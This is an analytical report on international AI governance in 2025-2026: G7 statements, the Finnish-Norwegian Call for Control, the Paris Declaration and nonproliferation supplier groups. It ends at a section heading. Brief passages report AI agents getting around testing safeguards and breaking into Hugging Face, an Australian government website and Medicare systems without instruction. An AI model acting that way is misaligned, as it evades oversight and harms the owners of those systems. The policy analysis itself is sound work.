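Canada held the presidency in 2025 and moved the emphasis from risk to economic growth. The leaders' statement on AI at Kananaskis that June was mainly about helping small companies and public services use the technology. The industry, digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2025) met in Montreal on 9 December and said they wanted to advance "economic competitiveness and prosperity".

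Canada's presidency still produced detailed commitments. Energy and environment ministers, including the Americans, met in Toronto on 30 and 31 October and agreed on an Energy and AI Work Plan. It has 21 commitments, the second most of the nine documents from that meeting, according to the G7 Research Group, a network at the University of Toronto that studies the summits. The Trump administration had little interest in a text about AI safety, so Canada, which needed everyone's agreement, had good reason to write about growth and electricity. Canada probably didn't mind this focus, because it was worried about its own economy.

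At Kananaskis, Canada abandoned the traditional long communiqué. The leaders instead adopted short statements on separate subjects, so an argument about one did not hold up the others. France did the same at Evian. The drawback is that leaders can drop a difficult subject without the omission being obvious.

The G7's ministerial tracks sometimes build little on each other's work, as France's digital ministers' meeting on 29 May 2026 shows. After months of negotiation, ministers made progress on protecting children online but "only nodded to AI's energy impact", according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). Seven months earlier, the G7's energy ministers had agreed on a work plan on the subject. The digital ministers may have thought that this plan settled the matter, or their governments may have become less willing to discuss it.

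CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety* reports that the ministers called for "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" and for more use of it by smaller businesses. No G7 member would object to either goal. In the introduction to their declaration, the ministers of the G7 (2026) promised an approach that would address the problems of both users and providers, raise productivity and strengthen national competitiveness, which shows that Canada's priorities lasted beyond its presidency.

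### Evian: one paragraph on frontier models

G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June 2026, just after the US government had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. On the last day they held a working session with about a dozen heads of technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The leaders discussed access to frontier models and threats to national security.

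The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements, by Macron's count. They cover subjects such as cancer, Ebola, drug trafficking and the safety of children online, but none is specifically about AI. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) addresses frontier models in the last paragraph of its section on the global economy, which ends with quantum technologies.

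In that paragraph the leaders give finance ministers and central bank governors a mandate "to further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks arising from artificial intelligence". The ministers and governors are to involve financial supervisors, banks and technology companies, and to consider productivity and jobs as well as the financial sector. Because of recent frontier models, the leaders want the G7 cyber expert group to share more information and work out best practices, but only "as appropriate". They also encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk more with the relevant bodies in "existing G7 groups".

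The cyber expert group advises finance ministries and central banks on protecting the financial system from hackers, so both named recipients of the leaders' requests work in finance. This focus makes some sense because banks are an obvious target for hackers, and iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that security experts feared Anthropic's Mythos, a model built to find software flaws so that defenders can fix them, could also speed up attacks. The United States has also long worked with the other members on financial security, so this may have been the easiest way for its negotiators to accept any sentence on frontier models.

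The leaders assigned no work to digital ministers or to the AI security institutes, whose staff test the models. They also left biological weapons and loss of control out of the statement. They didn't specify what the finance ministers or the expert group should produce, or when, so a minister could meet their request by raising the subject once.

The need for unanimity doesn't fully explain the weak wording, because the leaders made specific commitments on other subjects at the same summit. They adopted a declaration on critical minerals with an annex of 195 projects, worth €64 billion in joint investment according to Macron, and promised more than €1 billion in emergency aid against Ebola. All the members want more secure supplies of minerals and fewer deaths from Ebola. Their interests differ more on frontier models, because one member has the leading companies and had just shown the others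 that it could cut off their access.

### What Macron described but the leaders did not adopt

The G7 leaders approved a paragraph on AI in a statement about growth, but no separate declaration on AI. Two news reports of the summit that seem to contradict each other are therefore both right. iTnews reports that the leaders pledged closer coordination on AI in a joint statement, while Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reports that they explored common principles but did not agree on a joint declaration.

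Macron's press conference suggests what a separate declaration might have contained. He spoke of better regulation of frontier models, to keep them away from authoritarian regimes and people who could threaten cybersecurity, and of marking content made by AI. He also announced that several democracies would build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" in the following months to set common standards and share what they learn about the effects on security. The growth statement includes none of this, nor does it include the "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, which the leaders also discussed.

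His wording suggests how much agreement there was on each point. He called the nine statements "all unanimous", but said that only "several of us" had stressed better regulation and the marking of AI content, and added that he would push for action in Europe. He claimed a "broad consensus" for international cooperation on frontier models. He also said that the leaders had agreed on the platform. They may have, but only he, as host, has described that agreement, so the other governments could later give a different account of it.

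The final text doesn't show whether negotiators drafted these ideas and then deleted them or never drafted them at all. When Washington imposed its ban, the sherpas had been working for months and had only days left, which was hardly enough time to negotiate a serious response. Even with more time, "regulation" and "common standards" would have been difficult to agree on, since American officials publicly opposed global standards for AI that year.

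### Two views of the result

The G7 Research Group published a mostly favourable assessment a month later. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reports that 47 per cent of the leaders' commitments at Kananaskis concerned digital subjects, after years of growth. The share fell at Evian. Bitter attributes the fall to the large number of commitments overall and the crises that filled the agenda, and argues that the substance of the digital commitments "more than compensated" for their lack of quantity. He also sees a tension between the other members' desire to cooperate with the United States on AI and their heavy spending to depend on it less.

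Bitter is right about the tension, but his praise for the substance seems too generous. His evidence includes the request to the cyber expert group, which is qualified by "as appropriate", and the presence of the companies' leaders, which shows that the G7 took the subject seriously but isn't a commitment. He also writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to share data and to use "impartial evaluations and common standards" when assessing AI models and algorithmic systems. That would be a substantial promise and would make the criticism above too harsh. But the phrase isn't in the growth statement, and Bitter doesn't name the text he is quoting. It may come from the leaders' call on children's safety online, in which case it may cover much less than he implies.

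CP24 was less impressed, calling the digital ministers' May declaration a "limited deal" that had taken months. That description fits the Evian paragraph even better. The digital ministers at least adopted a text about technology, while the leaders met with the heads of the most important AI companies and then asked finance officials to continue the discussions.

Still, the paragraph has some value. The Trump administration accepted in writing that frontier models bring "potential risks" and that governments should share more information about them. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, which attended as partners, also supported the statement. Brazil and India attended too, but the statement does not list them as supporters.

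### After the summit

Macron said that ministers would meet in September to complete the work on the platform, and that France would keep working on AI until its presidency ended in December. Digital and technology ministers met online on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they discussed AI security and the protection of young people online, and that the meeting ended with a chair's statement on AI security. The statement included the option of setting up a specialist high-level group.

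That would go beyond the leaders' text, which mentions only existing groups, and it sounds like a modest version of Macron's platform. But four months after Evian it was still an option, and France had put it forward in a chair's statement rather than a joint one. One or more members may have refused to sign a joint text, or perhaps nobody tried to negotiate one for a short online meeting.

Outsiders will find it harder to follow what became of the requests to finance ministers and the cyber expert group. Officials can discuss and share information entirely in private, and central banks have good reasons not to publish what they learn about weaknesses in payment systems. If the leaders had asked for a report by December, outsiders could at least have checked whether it appeared.

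### The foreign ministers in November

G7 foreign ministers returned to the subject in Paris on 9 and 10 November. They held a session on frontier models and international security with invited partners, according to Arab News' *Saudi FM takes part in G7 session on AI*. Ministers from Saudi Arabia, Egypt, South Korea, Ukraine and Brazil attended the meeting. The guests could speak, but only the G7 ministers and the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, issued the declaration afterwards.

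AI is one of nearly twenty subjects in that declaration, alongside Haiti, food security and the protection of satellites. The fullest summary of the AI passage is in Day.Az's *G7 ölkələri süni intellekt texnologiyalarının təhlükəsizliyinin vacibliyini vurğulayıb*, which relays a report by Azerbaijan's state news agency. The ministers see great opportunities in advanced AI for science and the economy, along with social and economic risks. They want developers to put people first and follow safety principles. They warn that hostile states or other groups could use the models to commit cyber attacks and other crimes, and to develop or improve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They therefore call for stronger security and resilience in how AI is governed.

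This describes the dangers more clearly than the leaders did in June, and it mentions weapons, which the leaders' paragraph did not. Foreign ministers deal with arms control, so they could more easily accept a sentence about weapons than finance ministers could. But in Day.Az's summary, the ministers name no country or company in connection with AI, set no deadline and create no new body. Elsewhere in the declaration, they name China for supplying Russia with weapons and components. If the American delegation wanted the declaration to repeat its accusation that Chinese companies copy American models, it either didn't ask for this or didn't persuade the others.

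The summary also does not mention AI systems that act without anyone's instruction, although by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and into an Australian government website. Like the Five Eyes ministers in August, the G7 ministers focused on people who misuse AI. Misuse is easier to agree on because every government opposes hackers and terrorists. A sentence about loss of control would have been partly about American companies, and the American minister would have had to approve it.

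He does not seem to have persuaded the others to adopt his president's term. Weeks earlier, the State Department had ordered its staff to write "super intelligence" in nearly everything, but Day.Az lists the subject as advanced artificial intelligence models, and Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026) also uses the Turkish for "artificial intelligence". A translator could have replaced an unfamiliar term with the usual one, but this probably didn't happen in both languages without either report mentioning it.

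## Declarations that any government may sign

On 9 November 2026, the day the G7 foreign ministers began their meeting in Paris, Macron brought together about 50 people, many of them by video, to agree on another text about AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part, but the United States didn't sign. Macron published the text anyway, with the signatures of those who did. In the G7, an American refusal would have stopped the text or reduced it to a chair's statement.

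One or two governments draft an open declaration and settle the wording with a few others whose support they especially want. They then invite all other governments to sign, either through their embassies or directly between leaders' offices. A foreign ministry may have only days to consult other ministries, because the drafting governments want many signatories on launch day. It can accept or decline, but it usually can't negotiate changes to the text.

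A state that refuses to sign can't block the text, but it may still influence it, because drafters who badly want its signature can soften the wording before publication. Refusing is also more visible than bargaining privately over a sentence in a G7 statement, because newspapers name the states that didn't sign. Most such texts have no secretariat to oversee them after the launch, and the signatories needn't meet again or report what they have done.

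### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Computer Weekly reported that 28 governments and the EU signed its declaration, and BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that the United States and China were both among them. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control", according to the UK government. They also planned to study these risks together and develop policies to address them. The declaration did not oblige them to do anything in particular, but the United States and China had both signed the same statement about losing control of AI. Neither country signed either of the two main texts of 2026.

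The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced several texts. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, which led to the International Network. At the time, the UK government expected the institutes to share information about models and to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". Ministers from a larger group of countries, which did not include China, signed a separate statement. Sixteen companies promised to publish how they would measure severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep those risks below limits they set themselves.

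At the Paris summit of February 2025, 61 countries, including China, France and India, initially signed a declaration for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, as Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reports. The United States and Britain did not sign, though their objections were nearly opposite. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill an industry that was just taking off. The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Britain may also have wanted to avoid a split with Washington, but it didn't give that as its reason.

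The New Delhi summit of February 2026 ended with another non-binding declaration and voluntary promises by companies to study the effects of AI. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion column, dismisses the declaration as language that dozens of countries can sign "without changing a thing". It also notes that the organisers dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name after Bletchley. The criticism of the text seems right, but even weak summits can have useful by-products, such as the network of institutes that came out of Seoul.

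In February 2023, the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague. American diplomats discussed it with other governments, revised it, and relaunched it that November with about thirty endorsements. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states agree to review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

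The first version also had a sentence on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the revised version left out. The United States may have had its own reasons for removing it, but the change made the declaration easier for others to sign. Unlike most AI declarations, this one had some follow-up. The endorsing states met near Washington in March 2024 to compare how they were putting it into practice.

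### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their declaration on 21 September 2026, as leaders arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly. Støre said they were responding to concerns raised by people in AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

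Some leaders agreed to sign by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre texted Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Ten minutes is not long enough for a foreign ministry to approve a declaration, so either Carney's officials had already seen a draft or he was confident that it asked nothing difficult of Canada.

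The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders note that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and insist that AI must remain under human control. They make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
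2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds".

The word "mandatory" is stronger than anything the G7 has agreed on AI, but a company can't make testing mandatory for its competitors, or in any serious sense for itself. Only a legislature or regulator can do that, and none of the leaders promised a law. The third request would also leave most of the work to later negotiations. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. Støre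 compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but the Call does not mention inspectors.

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish list covers 20 countries and the European Commission but has 22 names, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. She may have counted the EU twice, or another country may have joined by the next day, since the Call remains open. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates signed rather than their heads of state or government.

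Singapore was the only signatory from east or south-east Asia. Explaining the decision, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that his digital minister, Josephine Teo, said practical work must back up this cooperation and mentioned Singapore's own AI safety institute. Singapore had already helped lead joint tests of AI models, so its signature is stronger evidence of practical commitment than one from a country with no testers.

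The sharpest criticism came from Matthias Spielkamp, who runs AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin. He welcomed the attempt to protect society but thought politicians had misunderstood the problem. In his view, they are losing control of the companies, not the technology, and the companies can carry on undisturbed for the years it takes to negotiate a global agreement. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to hold developers liable. He told the news agency AWP, whose report is on cash.ch, that the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

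Stubb and Støre do not seem to have answered Spielkamp publicly. They could reply that only their third request needs a long UN negotiation, and that the Call doesn't stop prosecutors from acting now. Most signatories also can't do what Spielkamp wants, because countries such as Kenya and Iceland have little power over a company in San Francisco. And hacking laws generally require intent, which is hard to prove when an agent breaks into a website without anyone telling it to. But Spielkamp's criticism is strongest against von der Leyen and Merz, who also signed, because the Commission and the German authorities do have laws to enforce.

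### The Paris Declaration

The French presidency calls Macron's text of 9 November the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is easy to confuse with the Finnish and Norwegian one. The Government of the Netherlands published the full text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

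Early reports gave other numbers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and BetaKit both counted six countries and ten companies. That count did not include Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, whose leaders had taken part in the meeting but may have needed longer to approve the text at home. The tenth company was Sakana AI of Japan, and nobody has publicly explained why it is not on the Dutch list.

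The signatories make three main commitments. They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing the risks they pose of cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They accept that everyone involved, from developers to governments, has responsibilities that depend on their role. They also promise to share information and build early warning systems.

Some of the details are good. Developers commit to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". A rule that applied only after release would not have covered the agent behind the Medicare breach. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers a safe and confidential way to report dangers. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, which would help countries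 that can't afford their own tests.

Other promises have large exceptions. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows some outside testing could read the second condition as permission to change nothing. The shutdown commitment covers only models within a developer's control, which excludes open models that other people have downloaded. Several signatories publish such models. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

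The strongest-sounding sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, so the commitment is only as strict as those standards. It adds little in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, because the government there mostly relies on voluntary arrangements.

The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to gather companies' commitments to an international response to the risks of the most advanced models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). That slightly overstates its novelty, since 16 companies had made safety commitments at Seoul, and the Paris text cites them. The declaration seems to be the first AI summit text that both companies and governments signed. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says it lacks teeth. That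 criticism seems fair, because the signatories set no shared limit on risk, no timetable and no penalty.

### How the two texts compare

| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission on the first list | Nine governments and nine companies |
| Duties of companies | Transparent safety protocols, mandatory testing before release, access for independent evaluators | Disclosure of capabilities and known risks, ways to shut models down, support for independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
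| Duties of states | Coordinate standards, share incident reports, widen access to expertise | Help build an evaluation framework, clarify liability, protect whistleblowers |
| Main verbs | "call for", "explore" | "commit", "agree", "recognize" |
| Incident reporting | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | Signatories see value in common classifications and timely sharing, with no deadline |
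| Proposed institution | A body to set standards, enable verification and convene states | None, though signatories may explore whether "a cooperation mechanism" would help |

The leaders who signed the Call could use the word "mandatory" freely because they were mostly asking other people to act. The Paris signatories are more careful, since they mostly make promises about their own conduct. Fewer governments signed the Paris text, but it is no stronger on testing, because every sentence also had to be acceptable to the companies and to Britain and Japan, which had both stayed out of the Call.

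The Call and the Paris Declaration are both weakest on incidents, despite the Medicare breach. Neither requires a company to tell a foreign government anything by a deadline. Australia signed the Call but not the Paris Declaration.

### Who stayed out, and why

Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. The G7 members split in every possible way:

- Canada signed both.
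- Germany signed only the Call.
- Britain, France and Japan signed only the Paris Declaration.
- Italy and the United States signed neither.

Governments seldom explain why they haven't signed a declaration, but the United States has at least explained its general objection. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that Trump also argued against sharing after meeting Xi Jinping that week, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." But he agreed with Xi on a hotline for high-risk AI incidents, so he objects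 to common rules and institutions more than to exchanging warnings. That may be why Bessent could join the Paris discussion without signing.

China takes almost the opposite position. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that states should soon form "a consensus-based global governance framework". He objected to "exclusive small circles" in technology, meaning Pax Silica. China has not publicly said why it stayed out of the Call, and it isn't clear whether anyone texted Xi about it. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China has little reason to accept a slowdown now, because it is catching up on models and can add electricity faster than the United States. That may be true, but a slowdown isn't part of the Call. China may instead have stayed out because it prefers the AI organisation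 it founded.

Burnham did not directly say why Britain stayed out either. He told the General Assembly that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" and would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to bring together other countries' initiatives, including Norway's. In Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, former cabinet minister Darren Jones offered another explanation, that the government would want to stay aligned with Washington because Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models. Jones saw no reason why this should stop Britain from signing and urged it to do so.

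His explanation was partly a guess, but it fits the dates. According to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), Burnham was about to meet Trump for the first time, and he also announced a defence partnership with the United States on AI in his UN speech. Seven weeks later Burnham signed the Paris text, which does not require testing or create a new UN institution.

France gave no public reason for not signing the Call. Macron certainly cared about the issue, since his government had asked the Security Council to take up AI that same week, and he was discussing regulation with Carney at about the time Carney got Støre's message. He may have wanted to wait for a declaration of his own. The Paris Declaration credits the Call among the efforts that laid its groundwork, so France, Britain and Japan have praised the Call, though they still haven't signed it.

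Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, came closest to stating a principle. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), after the Paris meeting she supported more exchanges on how to assess risks and mentioned Japan's own institute, but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. A government that holds this view would find it hard to sign a declaration that demanded mandatory testing everywhere.

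Germany's absence from the Paris list probably means less than it seems to. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* asked whether Macron was bypassing the EU, because no EU official appeared on the list of participants. Merz wasn't on it either. Every government whose leader joined the meeting eventually signed, while the United States, which sent a minister, did not. None of the 15 countries that signed only the Call had a leader there. The list of signatories therefore largely matches the guest list, and we can infer little from it about whether Germany, Spain or Singapore would have signed if Macron had invited them. The declaration remains open for them to join.

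### What a count of signatures hides

An invented example shows the trade-off between how many states sign a declaration and how strong it is. Suppose five states will each sign any text up to a certain strength and refuse anything stronger. On a scale from 0 to 10, their limits are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9.

| Strength of the text | Signatures |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 |

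If every government must agree to the text, as in the G7, its strength can't exceed 2. If governments instead write an open text at strength 5, they lose two signatures but get commitments two and a half times as strong, which looks worthwhile.

Now suppose that the state with the limit of 2 hosts 80 per cent of frontier AI development, while the other four host 5 per cent each. The unanimous text covers all development at strength 2. The open text has 60 per cent of the possible signatures but covers only 15 per cent of development. Multiplying strength by coverage gives 2 for the unanimous text (2 × 1) and 0.75 for the open one (5 × 0.15). The score is crude, because nobody can measure a promise on a scale from 0 to 10. But a newspaper report that three out of five states signed the open text would give the wrong impression of how much AI development it affects.

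One way around this is to ask companies to sign. If developers responsible for half of the host state's share accept the text at strength 5, the text covers 55 per cent of development and scores 2.75, more than the unanimous text. Macron did something like this in Paris, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their government did not. Google and Meta did not sign either. But a company can break its promise, and the government best placed to enforce it never agreed to do so.

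The Call's signatories could also write its text into their own laws and apply it to any company that sells to their citizens, as the EU does with the AI Act. Canada, Australia, the EU and the other signatories are together a large enough market for developers to care about, but none of them has promised to do this.

The limits can also mislead. The countries that push hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI rather than host its leading developers, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek retelling of the Wall Street Journal's report. A leader whose country has no frontier developer gives up little by asking for mandatory tests. In the example, the state with a limit of 9 may have strong convictions or just have nothing to lose. Many analysts quoted in that report doubt that a global standards body would achieve much without American and Chinese support.

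A government that refuses to sign a declaration can change its position. In 2018 France launched the Paris Call, an open declaration on cybersecurity, which the United States refused to sign under Trump but joined under President Biden in 2021. Companies in a reluctant state may also be more willing to cooperate than their government. Altman and Amodei both told the UN in September 2026 that they wanted a global body to set standards for AI. But American companies disagree with each other. A milder proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for voluntary testing up to 30 days before release, stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk told Trump that they opposed it.

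### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to get both breadth and strength. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and that Britain would put this principle at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The agreement he wants is a "Manchester Compact", and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four "guardrails":

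1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham wants the members to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He based his warning on advice from the institute, which believes, but is not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

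The G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which joined either 2026 text, so an agreement there would cover far more of the world's AI development. But the G20 normally works by consensus, and Trump has said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Members might accept a sentence on human control, since Xi also says AI should always be under human control and the American government accepted something similar at Bletchley. Fast incident reports and independent checks would cost American companies more, and Washington is likely to resist them.

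Burnham could instead let any government sign the compact, as Macron did, and ask the companies to join. He does not seem to have said whether he would accept this. He would then have to decide what to do with the Norwegian and Finnish proposal, which he promised in September to bring into the G20, because Trump would probably object most to its demand for mandatory testing.

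## Lessons from nonproliferation supplier groups

Exporters of nuclear, chemical and missile technology faced Burnham's choice between a broad agreement and a strong one decades before governments faced it over AI. Since the 1970s they have worked through supplier groups, in which exporting states informally agree to apply the same controls to sensitive goods. Treaties forbid some of the most dangerous sales, but the groups' rules go further. Although these rules are not legally binding, members refuse sales under them even though their own companies lose the revenue, a sacrifice that few declarations on AI have called for.

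### Three groups and the events behind them

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and in 1978 they published guidelines through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), attributes the explosion to "a non-nuclear-weapon State" without naming India.

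The NSG then did very little until 1991. Meanwhile Iraq, which had promised not to build nuclear weapons, bought industrial equipment that the guidelines did not cover and used it to make equipment the guidelines did cover. In 1992 the members responded with a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and rules on what to do when a member refuses a sale. They also agreed to sell nuclear equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if it let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities.

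Chemical weapons led to a similar group, the Australia Group. In early 1984, UN investigators found that Iraq had used these weapons against Iran and had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several countries restricted exports of these chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia therefore proposed a meeting, which took place in Brussels in June 1985, according to the Australia Group's *History*. The group later extended its controls to biological agents and the equipment for making them.

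The G7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. They were mainly worried about rockets and drones that could carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, which was roughly what it took to deliver a simple nuclear weapon.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1975 | 1985 | 1987 |
| Members | 48 governments | 42 countries and the EU | 35 countries |
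| Main items | Nuclear material and equipment, dual-use goods | Chemicals, germs, toxins, equipment for making them | Rockets, drones, their parts and technology |
| Russia | Member | Not a member | Member |
| China | Member since 2004 | Not a member | Not a member |

All three groups decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. Each member applies the rules through its own law and decides for itself whether to license an export. The NSG does not vote on individual sales, and it has no secretariat or general budget. Japan distributes its documents, the United States runs its information system and Germany hosts its website. The MTCR has only one absolute prohibition, on exporting factories for the most dangerous class of missiles it covers, and no procedure for checking that members comply.

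Customs officers can use the control lists to apply a general promise to specific goods. The NSG keeps its dual-use list narrow and technical, limited to goods that matter for weapons and that governments can realistically control. All three groups also have "catch-all" rules, under which a government can stop an unlisted item if it suspects the buyer wants it for a weapon. Without such rules, a buyer could study the list and order something just outside it.

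### How one country's refusal reaches the others

When a member refuses a sale, it sends the others a denial notification. Suppose a trading company wants a corrosion-resistant vessel that a factory could use to make either pesticides or nerve gas:

1. The company orders the vessel from a Dutch manufacturer, which applies for an export licence.
2. Dutch officials find that the company has bought for a chemical weapons programme, and refuse.
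3. The Dutch government notifies the other members of the Australia Group, identifying the item and the buyer.
4. The company asks a South Korean manufacturer for a similar vessel.
5. South Korean officials check the earlier notifications and find the Dutch one.
6. They ask the Dutch government why it refused, and only then make their own decision.

If the Netherlands has refused a sale, South Korea may still approve it, but the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) require it to consult the Netherlands first. This is meant to prevent undercutting, in which one supplier makes a sale that another has refused for security reasons. South Korean officials will find it harder to approve the sale after hearing the Dutch evidence, and if they approve it anyway, the Dutch will know who is responsible.

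The rule has gaps. It applies only if the same buyer wants the same chemical or germ, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, so a new front company may escape it. Refusals can also expire, and the rule does not cover those made under catch-all powers, which members often use when a buyer tries to get around the controls.

The invented case also shows why suppliers tell each other about refusals. Suppose five countries make the vessel, the buyer asks each in turn, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the first country's notice of its refusal raises the chance of refusal to 95 per cent for each of the other four, the chance that all five refuse rises to 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 65 per cent. If a sixth country outside the group sells to anyone, the buyer always gets the vessel.

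Members have not always sent the notices. The fullest public audit is GAO's *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002), which covers these three groups and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a fourth group for conventional arms and other dual-use goods. GAO counted 951 notices, 66 per cent from three countries. Depending on the group, between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never sent one. Some may have had nothing to refuse. Australia, France and Japan informally discouraged exporters from submitting applications that would be refused, so there was no refusal to report.

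The United States also failed to tell the Australia Group about 27 sales it had refused, 15 of which involved chemicals that could serve as ingredients for weapons. The State Department replied that the United States had refused those sales for other reasons, but the group's secretariat thought it should have reported them anyway.

The groups also distributed notices at different speeds. The NSG sent them electronically in about two days, while the MTCR sent them on paper once a month. The chair of one group told GAO that a month was more than enough time for a buyer to find another seller. This was more than twenty years ago, and the systems have surely improved. But the three groups also did not share lists of the sales they had *approved*, so no one could easily tell whether one member had undercut another. Faster computers would not solve this deeper problem. An American official said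 the members policed themselves and relied on trust.

### The *BBC China* and the Proliferation Security Initiative

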